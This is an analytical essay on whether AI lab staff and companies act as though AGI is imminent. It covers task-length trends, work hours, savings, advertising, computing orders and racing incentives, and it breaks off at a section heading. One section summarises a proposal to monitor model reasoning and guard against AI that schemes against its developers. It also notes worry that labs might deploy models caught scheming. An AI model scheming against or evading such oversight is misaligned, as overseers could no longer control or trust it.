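The history alone doesn't show that the expectation is false. People wrote stories about travelling to the Moon long before anyone had a suitable rocket. Much of what believers in short timelines have predicted about particular abilities can also be checked in public. METR's early work found that the length of the tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months, and its study of nine benchmarks in fields such as science, mathematics and robotics found generally similar rates of improvement (METR lists both results). Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past results on four measures, then compared how well each curve predicted results it had not been fitted to. Three measures gave strong evidence of acceleration. The fourth gave none, and its inclusion suggests that the community doesn't count everything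 as confirmation.

Heaven's essay appeared on 30 October 2025, the month in which METR says the speed-up at Anthropic began. If METR's estimate is right, the company then made about two years' progress in one. In hindsight, "unmoored from reality" looks wrong, at least for programming and mathematics.

However, the measurements support weaker conclusions than many believers draw from them. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* complains that readers took METR's original trend as confirmation that AGI was less than five years away, when the study revealed little about AGI and gave some evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. Understanding AI points out that the tasks behind the trend are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, unlike a lot of human work. This matters even within programming, where a study listed in METR's *Notes*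 found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests.

The main disagreement is over whether progress on tasks like these means AI will be able to do most economically valuable work. Trends show that AI is getting better at long, well-specified tasks, and it is reasonable to expect this to continue. But no trend yet measures how much of a hospital manager's job consists of such tasks, or how quickly the rest will come to consist of them. Heaven's criticism applies most strongly to people who don't notice they are assuming that this progress will extend to most work, because all their friends assume it too.

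### Ten colleagues and one chart

Even a sound measurement can become something people repeat to one another. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says researchers, engineers and businesspeople have endlessly reposted METR's chart of task lengths, and quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the chart "many people's first introduction" to the case that AI will be a big deal.

As an invented example, suppose a new employee at a lab asks ten colleagues when AGI will arrive and averages their answers, each of which is typically wrong by five years. If the colleagues reached their answers independently, many of their errors would cancel out, and the average would typically be wrong by 5/√10, or about 1.6 years. But if they all started from the same chart, any error in it would push their answers in the same direction. If the correlation between any two colleagues' errors were 0.9, the average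 would typically be wrong by 5 × √(0.9 + 0.1/10), or about 4.8 years, which is hardly better than asking one person.

A standard formula converts this into a number of independent witnesses. For n people whose errors have a correlation of r:

equivalent number of independent witnesses = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.9, ten colleagues' opinions are equivalent to 10/9.1, or about 1.1, independent opinions. With a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to about 1.8. Adding more colleagues barely helps, since a hundred opinions with a correlation of 0.9 are also equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. The employee would do better to ask each colleague what she has seen that the others haven't, and to look for someone who works on a different kind of evidence.

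This happened on a large scale in November 2026. After METR published its findings on Anthropic, many people shortened their timelines at once, and Daniel Kokotajlo's baseline scenario now had an intelligence explosion in 2027. thezvi thought there had been "too much updating", though some of it was people catching up after updating too little before. The report was new evidence, and people who had not expected an acceleration had good reason to shorten their timelines. But anyone who shortened them again because many others had done so was counting the same report twice, and the redactions meant that few of those others could have checked it.

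Doubters can make the same mistake. The participant in METR's 2025 trial who had held back daunting jobs warned at the time that anyone still citing the slowdown three months later would be wrong to do so, because the models had already improved so much. Ten sceptics who cite that trial today are all relying on the same 16 programmers, who used tools from the first half of 2025.

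## Does it change how people work and plan their own lives?

Expecting AGI soon has changed what some people choose to work on, but it is harder to tell how much it affects their hours or savings. Staff at the labs work very long weeks, and many say they are living through a decisive moment, but rivals, strict managers and shares that could make them rich may also explain the hours. Their savings would be even weaker evidence of what they believe, because someone who fully expects AGI may still have good reasons to pay into a pension.

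### Ninety-hour weeks

Olsen and Bobrowsky reported in *AI Employees Put In 100 Hour Work Weeks* (Wall Street Journal, 2025) that top researchers and executives at the biggest labs regularly worked 80 to 100 hours a week. They were a fairly small group, mostly people who improve the core models or build new abilities into products, and they often kept working after lower-paid colleagues had gone home. Some had become multimillionaires, but several said they hadn't had time to spend the money. Madhavi Sewak, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said that nobody was taking holidays and that people had no time for friends or the "people they love".

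Tech workers gave the BBC similar accounts in August 2026, according to Correio Braziliense's *Líderes do setor dizem que IA significa menos horas de trabalho* (2026), which carried the BBC's report in Portuguese. They said that sprints at OpenAI and Anthropic, the bursts of work before a launch, could last several weeks and exceed 90 hours in seven days. A former employee who left OpenAI in 2025 described working at least 70 hours a week, with frequent crisis meetings and weekends spent catching up. In 2026 OpenAI encouraged other companies to try a four-day week on full pay, arguing that AI would soon make work much faster. The former employee said OpenAI had never tried it while they were there. Neither company answered the BBC's request for comment.

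These figures come from what workers told reporters, and people tend to remember their worst weeks. Data from Ramp, a company that handles corporate credit cards, provides a little independent evidence. Olsen and Bobrowsky report that it shows Saturday takeaway orders in San Francisco rising far above previous years. But Ramp's customers include many companies that aren't AI labs, and takeaway orders don't show when people stopped working.

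Executives and researchers working these hours at several companies told Olsen and Bobrowsky that their work was critical at a seminal point in history. "We're basically trying to speedrun 20 years of scientific progress in two years," said Josh Batson, a research scientist at Anthropic. He compared the intensity to his time in a COVID-19 testing lab, and said he and his colleagues were trying to understand the models faster than the models were changing.

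Batson's remark is the closest of these to a felt timeline, because he describes a deadline set by the technology. But he also called his subject the most interesting scientific question in the world, and many scientists work late purely out of interest.

### Would they work as hard without the belief?

People at companies with no frontier model work similar hours, so someone can keep such a schedule without expecting AGI. Axios' *Overwork is so back* (2025) describes a startup called Sonatic that advertised a job requiring on-site work "7 days a week", with free housing and a subscription to a dating service. Fortune (2025) reports that nearly all of the 80 staff at another startup, Rilla, work from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, a schedule known as 996. In *The Pulse #142* (August 2025), Orosz thought that weeks of more than 80 hours were becoming normal across AI startups and were unlikely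 to stop while the field was booming.

The long hours have other explanations too. Fortune points to mass layoffs, which put pressure on those who kept their jobs, and to competition with China after DeepSeek released a model on a par with some of the best American ones. Managers also ask for long hours. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told staff working on Gemini that 60 hours a week was the "sweet spot" for productivity. AI tools haven't necessarily reduced the workload, since in many cases, TechSpot reports, employers expect more output. Some of the talk may also be exaggerated. Lora Kelley told KQED, a San Francisco radio station, that part of it was "posturing and signaling" by people who felt insecure in their jobs.

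The former OpenAI employee's story fits these explanations better than a feeling that AGI is near. That person described extremely strict performance reviews, after which colleagues were suddenly gone, and that is enough reason to work on a Saturday. They now work at another AI startup for about 50 to 60 hours a week outside sprints. If the move didn't change their view of AGI, the ten or more extra hours a week at OpenAI were due to the employer. The timing of sprints, just before product launches, suggests the same thing. Someone who felt that AGI was three years away might work hard all year, but would have no particular reason to work hardest before a launch.

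Belief and competition are connected, though. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, offered researchers multimillion-dollar packages to leave rival labs, and an employer is more likely to pay such sums if it expects AI to become enormously valuable. A researcher who thinks AGI is decades away may therefore work 80 hours a week because of what other people expect.

Taking time off is also compatible with real urgency. In the summer of 2025, while Meta was hiring away its researchers, OpenAI gave its staff a week's break, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Shuts Down for a Week*. For a company that expected AGI in three years, a week would be about 0.6% of the time left, which is little to give up to keep exhausted people from resigning.

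### Planning for 2027, then 2029, then 2027 again

Career choices are more informative, because people can explain what they gave up and why. *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, posted at the end of 2024 by Nikola Jurkovic, who writes about AI risk, describes how to make such choices. He wrote it mainly for people who want to make AI safer. He thought AGI was as likely to arrive before the end of 2027 as after, and by AGI he meant AI that could do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022. He drew on workshops with around 50 participants, though he says most of the ideas were his own.

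Jurkovic's central rule was that the only things that matter are those that have to be done before AGI, since AGI can do the rest. He suggested that anyone planning to do one thing in order to do another later consider doing the second thing now. For example, someone who meant to spend a year at an unrelated machine-learning company to get the credentials for a job at an AGI company should think about applying to the AGI company straight away. He didn't tell readers to overwork, though, and thought a three-year horizon called for much the same health habits as a ten-year one.

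In February 2026 Jurkovic moved his median forecast to the end of 2029, saying that his predictions for 2025 had been a bit too bullish and that AI had affected the world less than he expected. That November, after METR's report on Anthropic, he moved it earlier, to around the end of 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows AI down. A reader who changed her plans with every revision would have dropped her long projects, picked them up again in February and dropped them again in November. Jurkovic was right to change his forecast when the evidence changed, but a plan that only makes sense for one date is easily upset by such changes.

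In a later post, Jurkovic gave perhaps early 2028 as the median date for superintelligence if there is no slowdown. He urged non-technical people in AI safety to switch to work that could produce results within 6 to 12 months, such as persuading the labs or the state of California to slow development. He thought most of them weren't doing this. If he is right, the gap between felt and abstract belief exists even among people who chose their careers because of AI. But they may instead think that his date is too early, or that slower work is worth continuing in case it is.

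A short timeline is also a reason to hurry only if hurrying would achieve something. One reader asked Jurkovic why he felt any agency if AGI was so close, since the outcome might already be settled. He answered that a short deadline might make the problem harder to influence, but that it also made each additional person a larger share of the total effort. That may be a reason for a safety researcher to hurry, but a nurse who expects AGI in 2028 has no similar reason to work faster, however strongly she feels it is coming.

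Field and colleagues heard that people who believe advanced AI is imminent tend to join the labs, which is the career move one would most expect from them. But the labs also offer higher pay, more computing power and a chance to work on the best models, so people may join for other reasons. Someone who accepts less money to start sooner gives better evidence of feeling that time is short than someone who accepts more money.

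### Is it still worth going back to college?

Training looks like something a believer should give up, but the sums can come out the other way. Take the engineer who gives AGI a 69% chance of arriving by 2032, and suppose she can start a two-year master's course at the beginning of 2027. The course would cost her $150,000 in fees and lost pay, and would raise her salary by $15,000 a year for the next 30 years. If AGI doesn't arrive by 2032, assume she collects the full $450,000. If it does, assume her extra pay stops at the end of 2032, after four years and $60,000. Ignoring interest, her expected gain is:

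0.69 × $60,000 + 0.31 × $450,000 = $180,900

This is still more than the course costs. She should turn the course down only if she thinks the chance of AGI by 2032 is above about 77%. Longer training, such as a path that qualified her as a surgeon in 2038, would look much worse, because it would bring in no extra pay before AGI was due. So enrolling on the master's course wouldn't show that she didn't believe her own forecast.

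The forecast is even less useful for decisions about having children. A couple who take AGI seriously might have a baby soon to enjoy a few ordinary years, or they might wait two years to see what happens. Whether to continue a long project depends on why someone is doing it. Someone compiling a dictionary because the world needs one might leave it for a machine to finish, but someone who enjoys the work has no reason to stop.

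Lab staff talk in public far more about their hours than about their pensions or children. Asking the same employees about their retirement and family plans before and after a large change in their AI forecasts would give better evidence.

### Why savings look like a good test

Economists have an equation for how expected growth should affect saving. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use this kind of reasoning to ask whether financial markets expect transformative AI. In its simplest form the equation is:

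r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), ρ is impatience, g is how fast people expect their consumption to grow, and γ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. If γ is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. In that case, with impatience of 1%, the interest rate is 3% if expected growth is 2%, and 21% if it is 20%. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to go without things today, so borrowers must pay them far more to save.

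The chance that AI will kill everyone also gives people a reason to spend their money while they can. Chow and colleagues therefore argued that short timelines should mean high real interest rates whether people expect AI to go well or badly. Real rates on 30- to 50-year horizons were low, so either investors thought transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly underestimating it.

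The same reasoning applies to a single saver. Suppose the engineer's bank pays 3% after inflation, so $100 becomes $103 in a year. If she expects her consumption to grow by 2%, that $103 is worth about $100 to her today, and she loses nothing by saving. If she expects growth of 20%, the $103 is worth only about $85. By this standard, a lab employee who talks about explosive growth but puts money in the bank every month does not seem to believe what he says.

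Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) questions the theory itself, objecting that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth mainly brought new goods that people badly wanted, such as a treatment for ageing, they might save hard to afford them.

### Why a believer might still save

If AI takes the engineer's job, she could get poorer even while the economy grows by 20% a year. If she expects her consumption to fall by 5% a year, the equation gives 1% − 5%, or −4%, so she would save even if the bank charged her nearly 4% a year to hold her money.

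She probably doesn't know which way it will go. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that AGI will make her five times as well off or leave her with half of what she has now. With γ at 1, a dollar would be worth a fifth as much to her in the first case and twice as much in the second:

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.1

A dollar saved is therefore worth $1.10 to her, before allowing for interest and impatience, even though on average she expects to be 2.75 times as well off. Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive makes saving more valuable for the same reason. If she saves and AGI makes her rich, she has missed some restaurant meals, but if she spends everything and AGI doesn't come, she may be poor for thirty years.

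If machines do most of the work, income will go to whoever owns them, so she may also want to own assets before her wages fall. That would favor buying shares over keeping cash, though cash is useful to someone who expects to be out of work next year. Jurkovic told his readers to invest in line with their forecasts. He thought money would probably be useful while AI was taking off, but he wasn't sure it would be of any use after superintelligence arrived. He also advised them not to go into debt, because he expected AI research to require a government security clearance and debts can count against an applicant. For someone expecting to be rich, the equation implies roughly the opposite.

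A bet should be a more direct test than savings, and one reader asked Jurkovic to bet on whether superintelligence would arrive by the middle of 2029, his median forecast at the time. He declined for the time being, saying he was unsure whether people would be alive to collect, what money would be worth and whether anyone would honour the agreement. The reader also proposed a $10,000 bet at even odds that ran to the end of 2029 and would be settled by a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. The later deadline gave Jurkovic a slightly better than even chance of winning, by his own forecast.

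Someone who expects AGI to make him rich has good reason to refuse even the more generous version of the bet, so his doubts about betting need not be an excuse. Suppose he gave himself a 55% chance of winning and expected to be ten times as well off if he won. Each dollar he won would then be worth a tenth as much to him as a dollar he lost, and the other side would have to stake about $82,000 for him to risk $10,000.

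Where people keep their savings may be more informative than how much they save. An engineer who stops paying into a pension she can't touch until 2055, and puts the same amount into an account she can empty next year, has acted on her forecast about AI without saving any less.

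## Do the companies plan as if they expected it?

Much of what the AI companies do fits a sincere forecast of AGI within a few years, but most of it would also fit a company whose leaders had doubts. Sceptics claim they can tell the difference. They argue from *revealed belief*, the belief that a company's choices would imply if it made them sensibly. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A company whose leaders expected AGI within a few years would put nearly everything into building it and preparing for it.
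2. The leading companies spend effort on advertising, video apps and erotic chat, buy less computing power than their forecasts seem to call for, and have published no adequate plan for the arrival of AGI.
3. So their leaders don't really expect AGI within a few years.

The second premise is at least partly true. The first is weaker, because a company that expects AGI may still have to pay its bills until AGI arrives.

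### Adverts and wrestling videos

Newport gives the clearest version of the argument in *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?*, written soon after OpenAI launched its Sora app in the autumn of 2025. The app let people make short videos from written descriptions and scroll through other people's, much as on TikTok. Newport thought that a company that still expected its technology to run large parts of the economy wouldn't try to "make a quick buck" from fake videos of historical figures wrestling, or consider offering erotica to adults, as Sam Altman had just done. He concluded that OpenAI had spent tens of billions of dollars on what it hoped would be the most consequential invention in modern history, and had finally realised that the result wouldn't transform the world all at once.

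On this reading, OpenAI's leaders used to believe the forecast and then stopped. The AI Now Institute (2024) suggests that belief may never have mattered much. It describes the story of an almost living technology as something AI companies, especially OpenAI, used when they urgently needed a product to sell. Or the leaders may accept the forecast when asked but forget it when they plan products, like the economist who left AI out of her labour figures. We can't tell from the launch of an app which of these explanations is right.

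OpenAI may be releasing consumer products even though its staff still expect AGI soon. In *Why is OpenAI releasing products like Sora and Atlas?*, a LessWrong discussion (Atlas is OpenAI's web browser), one person thought the simplest explanation was that progress had stalled. Another thought consumer products would let OpenAI survive as an ordinary technology company if AGI took decades. Others suggested that the products encouraged the building of data centres that researchers could use later, or that a model must learn to simulate the world before it can become AGI. Only the first explanation requires anyone at OpenAI to have lost faith. Even someone who gives AGI by 2032 a 69% chance has reason to prepare for the 31% chance that it doesn't arrive by then.

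Altman's answer, quoted by The Independent, was that it was nice to make people smile and "hopefully make some money given all that compute need". The answer was convenient for him, but it is a good objection to the first premise. Better models need enormous computing power, so a company that expects to build AGI soon has more reason to want revenue now.

Advertising offers a rough test, because OpenAI and Google had different timelines and faced the same choice. In January 2026 OpenAI was preparing to test adverts below ChatGPT's answers for American adults on its free and $8-a-month plans, while Google had no plans for adverts in its chatbot, Gemini, according to The Hans India's *As OpenAI Tests Ads in ChatGPT, Google Keeps Gemini Ad-Free*. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, put AGI five to ten years away, later than his peers at OpenAI and Anthropic did, as Axios' *DeepMind CEO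 "surprised" OpenAI moved so fast on ads* (2026) reports. The adverts therefore came from the company with the shorter timeline, the opposite of what one would expect if they were a sign of disbelief. Hassabis suggested that OpenAI might "need to make more revenue". Google can pay for its AI from its search business. A comparison of two companies doesn't prove much, but the need for money seems to explain these adverts better than timelines do.

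OpenAI has since gone much further. Altman once called advertising a last resort, but The Business Index's *Sam Altman Called Ads A Last Resort Now They're Worth $1 Billion* (2026) put its advertising business at $1 billion a year. On 16 September 2026, thirteen days after Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents". Someone who clicks on an advert in ChatGPT can talk to an AI agent sponsored by the advertiser. In October, adverts arrived in ChatGPT's image generation, with safeguards that judge whether a conversation is emotionally vulnerable (Constantin, *OpenAI is putting ads inside ChatGPT's image generation*, 2026).

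The adverts and their timing provide very little evidence of whether Brockman meant the word, because he was applying it to a model that OpenAI already had to run for its customers. They would be better evidence about whether OpenAI expected to do most of the world's paid work by 2028, since a company that expected that might well ignore a billion dollars a year.

### Closing the video app

By April 2026 OpenAI had abandoned video generation. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, an interview with Kantrowitz, Brockman explained that the Sora models were "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT models behind ChatGPT, and that OpenAI didn't have the computing power to pursue both. The company put a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems first, and he said it couldn't fully supply even those. He also considered the debate about how far text models could go to be over,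 saying "it is going to go to AGI."

Anyone who thought OpenAI's leaders were less likely to expect AGI because they launched Sora should think it at least somewhat more likely after they closed the app. This follows from the rule about foreseeable changes of mind.

What OpenAI kept is consistent with Brockman's account. It continued Sora research for use in robotics, and it kept image generation because that runs on the same architecture as the text models. But image generation was also very popular, so a company that cared only about customers would have kept it too. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to retreat from Sora. In December 2025, Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI might pause Sora to concentrate on ChatGPT, which was competing closely with Google, and that Altman wanted to make more use of user feedback. Futurism took this to mean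 a push for engagement. Sora's launch and closure are both weak evidence about belief, since a company under commercial pressure might have done either.

Brockman admitted that concentrating on text models could mean missing something important. According to The Decoder, Kantrowitz had pointed out that Hassabis thought one of Google's image models felt particularly close to AGI. Two companies can both expect AGI and make opposite choices about images and video because they disagree about how to get there. An outsider therefore has to know which route a company believes in before inferring its timeline from its products.

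### A trillion dollars of computing

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a more technical version of the sceptic's argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025). He points out that labs pay a supply chain of companies to train their models in particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argues that this training is pointless if AI will soon learn on the job as people do, and that AGI isn't imminent if it won't.

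Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, holds something like a middle position. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, he said there was a good chance of solving on-the-job learning within a year or two, but that AI could earn trillions of dollars a year without it. If he is right, training a model to use Excel can be worth the money even if that training is obsolete by 2028.

Patel then asked why Anthropic didn't buy more computing power. Amodei had a hunch, which he put at about 50-50, that what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within one to three years. Patel thought it would be worth trillions, and couldn't reconcile this with Anthropic's talk of spending more responsibly than its competitors.

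Amodei replied that a company has to order data centres a year or two before it can use them. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and stood at an annual rate of around $10 billion at the start of 2026. Another two years of tenfold growth would bring it to $1 trillion at the end of 2027, and he could order $1 trillion a year of computing to match. But if revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. If revenue grew fivefold each year instead, it would reach $250 billion, a quarter of the computing bill.

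He was more confident about the technology than about the sales. He thought trillions in revenue might arrive a year or two after the geniuses existed, or conceivably five. An AI might discover cures for many diseases, but someone would still have to test the drugs, manufacture them and get them approved. He pointed out that people have had a polio vaccine for decades and are still trying to eradicate polio in the remotest places.

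Patel was not persuaded. He argued that the geniuses could start their own companies if existing ones didn't want them, and that a lab could also put them to work on improving AI. He thought that if Amodei's forecast was right, Anthropic should want $10 trillion of computing by 2029 at the latest. Amodei answered that the industry as a whole was on course for roughly what Patel described. By his rough figures, it was adding 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing in 2026 and tripling that every year, which would give about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion a gigawatt, that comes to between $3 trillion and $4.5 trillion a year. Patel later said Amodei's view still seemed compatible with thinking that trillions of dollars of value were ten years away. Amodei said this wasn't his view, and that he found it hard to imagine AI revenue not reaching the trillions before 2030.

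This is a good defence of Amodei's sincerity, but it makes his forecast less dramatic. Geniuses whose work might take five years to show up in revenue sound more limited than the ones Patel was imagining, and Patel suspected that he and Amodei meant different things by the phrase. People can at least check the prediction about revenue.

### When a believer should bet small

Amodei's reasoning is easier to follow with smaller, invented numbers. Suppose a firm thinks there is a 70% chance that powerful AI will arrive on time. If it commits $300 billion to computing, it will take in $500 billion if the AI is on time and $120 billion if it isn't. If it commits $100 billion, it will take in $170 billion or $120 billion. Its expected profits, in billions of dollars, are:

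large order: 0.7 × 500 + 0.3 × 120 − 300 = 86

small order: 0.7 × 170 + 0.3 × 120 − 100 = 55

The large order is better on average, but it loses $180 billion if the AI is late. The small order still makes $20 billion in that case. A firm with $100 billion in reserves wouldn't survive the larger order's loss, so it places the small order even though it sincerely believes the 70% figure.

On expected profit alone, the large order is better whenever the chance of timely AI is above about 61%. An outsider who ignored the firm's reserves would therefore wrongly conclude that its leaders privately put the chance lower than that. The inference would be more reasonable if the firm had $200 billion in reserve and could survive the loss, though its directors might still prefer not to risk most of that money.

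A large order can also suggest more belief than a firm has. Suppose the firm's shareholders can lose only the $100 billion in reserves, and lenders would bear the other $80 billion. The shareholders then do better on average with the large order if the chance that the AI arrives on time is above 48%. So a firm could place such an order while thinking that the AI will probably be late. It might also have no considered estimate. Amodei told Patel he had the impression that some competitors hadn't "written down the spreadsheet" and were spending because it sounded cool. He runs a rival company, so he isn't a neutral judge, but an outsider can't rule this out from the size of an order.

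### A plan for 2027

In January 2025, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their users, wrote in *What's the short timeline plan?* that an AI could plausibly replace a top researcher at a lab by 2027. He thought so partly because several companies had said much the same and were closest to the evidence. If people took such forecasts seriously, he argued, the companies should be far better prepared. He wanted them to publish detailed plans, leaving out any secrets, so that outsiders could find the flaws. He welcomed the safety policies they had already published but thought them too vague.

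Hobbhahn set two minimum goals. First, by the time an AI could replace a top researcher, its developer should have protected its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to at least the fourth of five security levels in a report by the think tank RAND. Second, the first AI to greatly speed up safety research must not be successfully scheming against its developers. For the second goal, he wanted companies to keep models' written reasoning readable, monitor it closely, and build safeguards that would work even against a hostile model. He compared his list to fitting a car with brakes before anyone has thought about airbags.

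Most of the replies addressed Hobbhahn's plan rather than his complaint. One reader objected that it assumed governments wouldn't react in time, and wanted a plan that included demonstrating dangerous capabilities to officials and deciding what the other labs should do if one pulled far ahead. Another thought monitoring would achieve little if companies, under pressure from competitors, kept using models they had caught scheming. A third thought the post was too gloomy, since leaving out one measure wouldn't make a catastrophe very likely. Hobbhahn conceded the point and said he meant the risk would be clearly higher than he was willing to take.

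That concession matters to the argument about belief because company leaders could agree with Hobbhahn about 2027 and still think his measures less essential than he does. Their thin planning would then reflect a lower estimate of the danger rather than doubt about the date. A company may also have an unpublished plan, and Hobbhahn expected that caution about publicity would stop companies from publishing as much as he wanted.

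The companies have published more since then. Anthropic has issued risk reports that cover the automation of its own research, although METR found that the August 2026 report understated how fast that research was accelerating. Such reports are useful to outsiders, but to have a plan, a company must also decide in advance what it will do when AI can replace its top researchers.

Security is a better test than publication. Hobbhahn pointed out that some security measures take years to develop, so a developer has to start on them early, when they may not seem necessary. One commenter read Google's safety framework as implying that its security was then below RAND's third level, which would leave it at least two levels short of Hobbhahn's minimum, the fourth level. Another, who had worked at Google for about four years from 2014, said its security was better than the US government's. If the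 first commenter was right, Google still had time to catch up under Hassabis's timeline of five to ten years, but a company that expected to need the fourth level in 2027 would have had to be working on it already.

### The clause about AGI

An April 2026 amendment requires OpenAI to keep sharing revenue with Microsoft through 2030 whether or not it reaches AGI. Under the earlier terms, announced in October 2025, the sharing would have ended once an independent expert panel verified that OpenAI had built AGI (Microsoft, 2025). The amendment keeps the percentage the same but caps the total (Microsoft, 2026).

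OpenAI gave up the right to stop paying once it reached AGI, which a sceptic could take as a sign that it didn't expect AGI by 2028. But it also gained a cap on its payments and the freedom to sell all its products through any cloud provider. Because the payments are a share of revenue, the cap is worth most to a company that expects its revenue to rise sharply.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue and expects to take in $50 billion, $100 billion, $200 billion and $400 billion in the four years from 2027 to 2030. Without a cap or a finding of AGI, it would pay $150 billion over that time. If the panel verified AGI at the end of 2028, it would pay only $30 billion. Now suppose Microsoft offers to cap the total at $60 billion if OpenAI gives up the AGI clause. OpenAI should refuse only if it thinks the panel is more than 75% likely to verify AGI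 by the end of 2028:

0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 150 = 60

Someone could be sure that AGI will exist by then and still doubt that a panel of experts will agree that it does, because its definition is so disputed. So OpenAI could have accepted the new terms whether or not its leaders expected AGI soon. Microsoft's willingness to cap the payments doesn't show disbelief either, because it held roughly 27% of OpenAI in October 2025 and would still profit as a shareholder if revenue soared.

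### Choices that could reveal a belief

A company's choice is good evidence of what its leaders expect only if they could have afforded to choose differently and would have done so with a different timeline. OpenAI's adverts aren't good evidence because the company needs the money on almost any timeline. Anthropic's caution about data centres isn't either, because a much larger order could have destroyed the company. The same caution would be better evidence at a company rich enough to survive a mistake.

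How a lab uses its existing computers may be more informative. Amodei gave Patel a simplified example in which a company spends $100 billion a year on computing, half of it to train new models and half to serve customers. Serving customers brings in $150 billion, leaving a profit of $50 billion. Patel objected that a company that expected rapid progress should put more than half into training and forgo the profit. He found it strange that Anthropic had told investors it planned to be profitable from 2028, which might be the year the geniuses arrived. Amodei answered that profit mostly means a company has underestimated demand. He also said that returns on training diminish, so another $20 billion might do more good spent on engineers or on serving customers.

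Amodei said that demand does much to determine how a lab splits its computing between customers and research, and a lab that served no customers couldn't raise the money for next year's computers. But moving some computing from customers to research reduces a company's profit, whereas ordering too many data centres can bankrupt it. If a lab turned away paying customers for a year so that its researchers could use the machines, that would be hard to explain unless its leaders expected the research to produce valuable results soon.

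Security work that takes years is informative for a similar reason. Every AI company has some reason to keep thieves out, but protecting a model against the most capable governments is a lot of work if a better model will replace it within months. A company that starts this work early probably expects to have something worth that much protection by the time it finishes.

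## Does feeling it make people more careful, or more eager to build first?

Feeling that AGI is near has made some people at the labs more careful and others more eager to build it first. Their reaction depends largely on whether they also think AGI is dangerous and what they expect their rivals to do. In the second half of 2026, alarm spread at OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies held back some of their work. But the timing suggests they were responding mainly to what their models had done.

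### "Act with the gravitas"

Jan Leike assumed that the feeling would bring caution. When he resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he complained that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and told staff to learn to feel the AGI and to "act with the gravitas appropriate for what you're doing" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). In his view, someone who puts a launch ahead of safety work accepts that AGI is coming but doesn't yet feel it.

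Leike's colleagues may have disagreed with him about safety. Ilya Sutskever, who had led the original chant and ran a safety team with Leike, resigned the same week and said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". He may have been saying this out of courtesy, but if he meant it, two people who both felt the AGI and had done the same job reached opposite conclusions about the company. Leike soon joined Anthropic, which also builds frontier models, so he was cautious about how to build AGI but not opposed to building it.

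A few weeks later, a former OpenAI researcher described the feeling having the opposite effect. Semafor's *AI workers warn that companies are silencing their concerns* (2024) quotes the researcher as saying that OpenAI was "really excited about building A.G.I." and "recklessly racing to be the first there". Excitement is an emotion, so if the description is accurate, these people felt the AGI in the sense used here and hurried because of it.

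Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, returned to Leike's idea in *An Alien Mind* on 6 September 2026. Racing ahead at all costs, he wrote, "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". Internalising a forecast more or less means closing the felt-belief gap, so he implies that anyone still racing hasn't closed it. That would be hard to disprove, since a critic can always say that a person who races hasn't really internalised the stakes. It is also less convincing because Pachocki himself spent the three years after his sobering night at the office in 2023 helping to build smarter machines.

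### Reasons to hurry

The scale of AGI's potential benefits is one reason to build it faster. If AGI would cure diseases, each year of delay means more deaths that it could have prevented. When OpenAI gave up video generation to concentrate on text models, Greg Brockman told Kantrowitz that the company had to choose its priorities partly because of "the incredible impact it's going to have very quickly".

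Fear of falling behind is another. In his essay, Pachocki recalls that OpenAI sought far more computing power after 2017 because its leaders thought they needed it to be at the frontier and influence what AGI did to the world. He makes nearly the same argument about 2026, writing that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because "it is the only way to remain at the frontier". The company could make its models better at research mathematics but gives this a low priority because of "the urgency we feel" about self-improvement and about automating alignment research, the work of making AI act as people intend. So this urgency is pushing OpenAI towards the development that Pachocki wants the world to approach slowly. He says greatly speeding up AI research isn't necessarily what researchers should do collectively, but he thinks OpenAI has to keep up while others carry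 on.

When he resigned in September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, accused Anthropic of racing to build advanced AI first because it believed it was the only responsible lab (Chivers, 2026, *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*).

Some invented numbers show how fear alone could lead a lab to race. Suppose its leaders think that AGI would end in disaster with a probability of 10% if they build it first at full speed, 5% if they build it first but carefully, and 20% if their rival builds it first. At full speed they have a 60% chance of being first, and if they take care, only 30%. The overall chance of disaster is then:

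full speed: 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 20% = 14%

careful: 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 20% = 15.5%

The lab should race even if its leaders care only about avoiding disaster. If they became twice as frightened and doubled every estimate of disaster, the total risk would be 28% with racing and 31% with taking care, so racing would look even better. Racing looks safer because they think the rival is more dangerous than they are. If they thought the rival at full speed was no more dangerous than they were, the risk would be 10% with racing and only 8.5% with taking care. Two labs can each think the other is the reckless one, in which case both will race.

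### Pachocki's argument from defence

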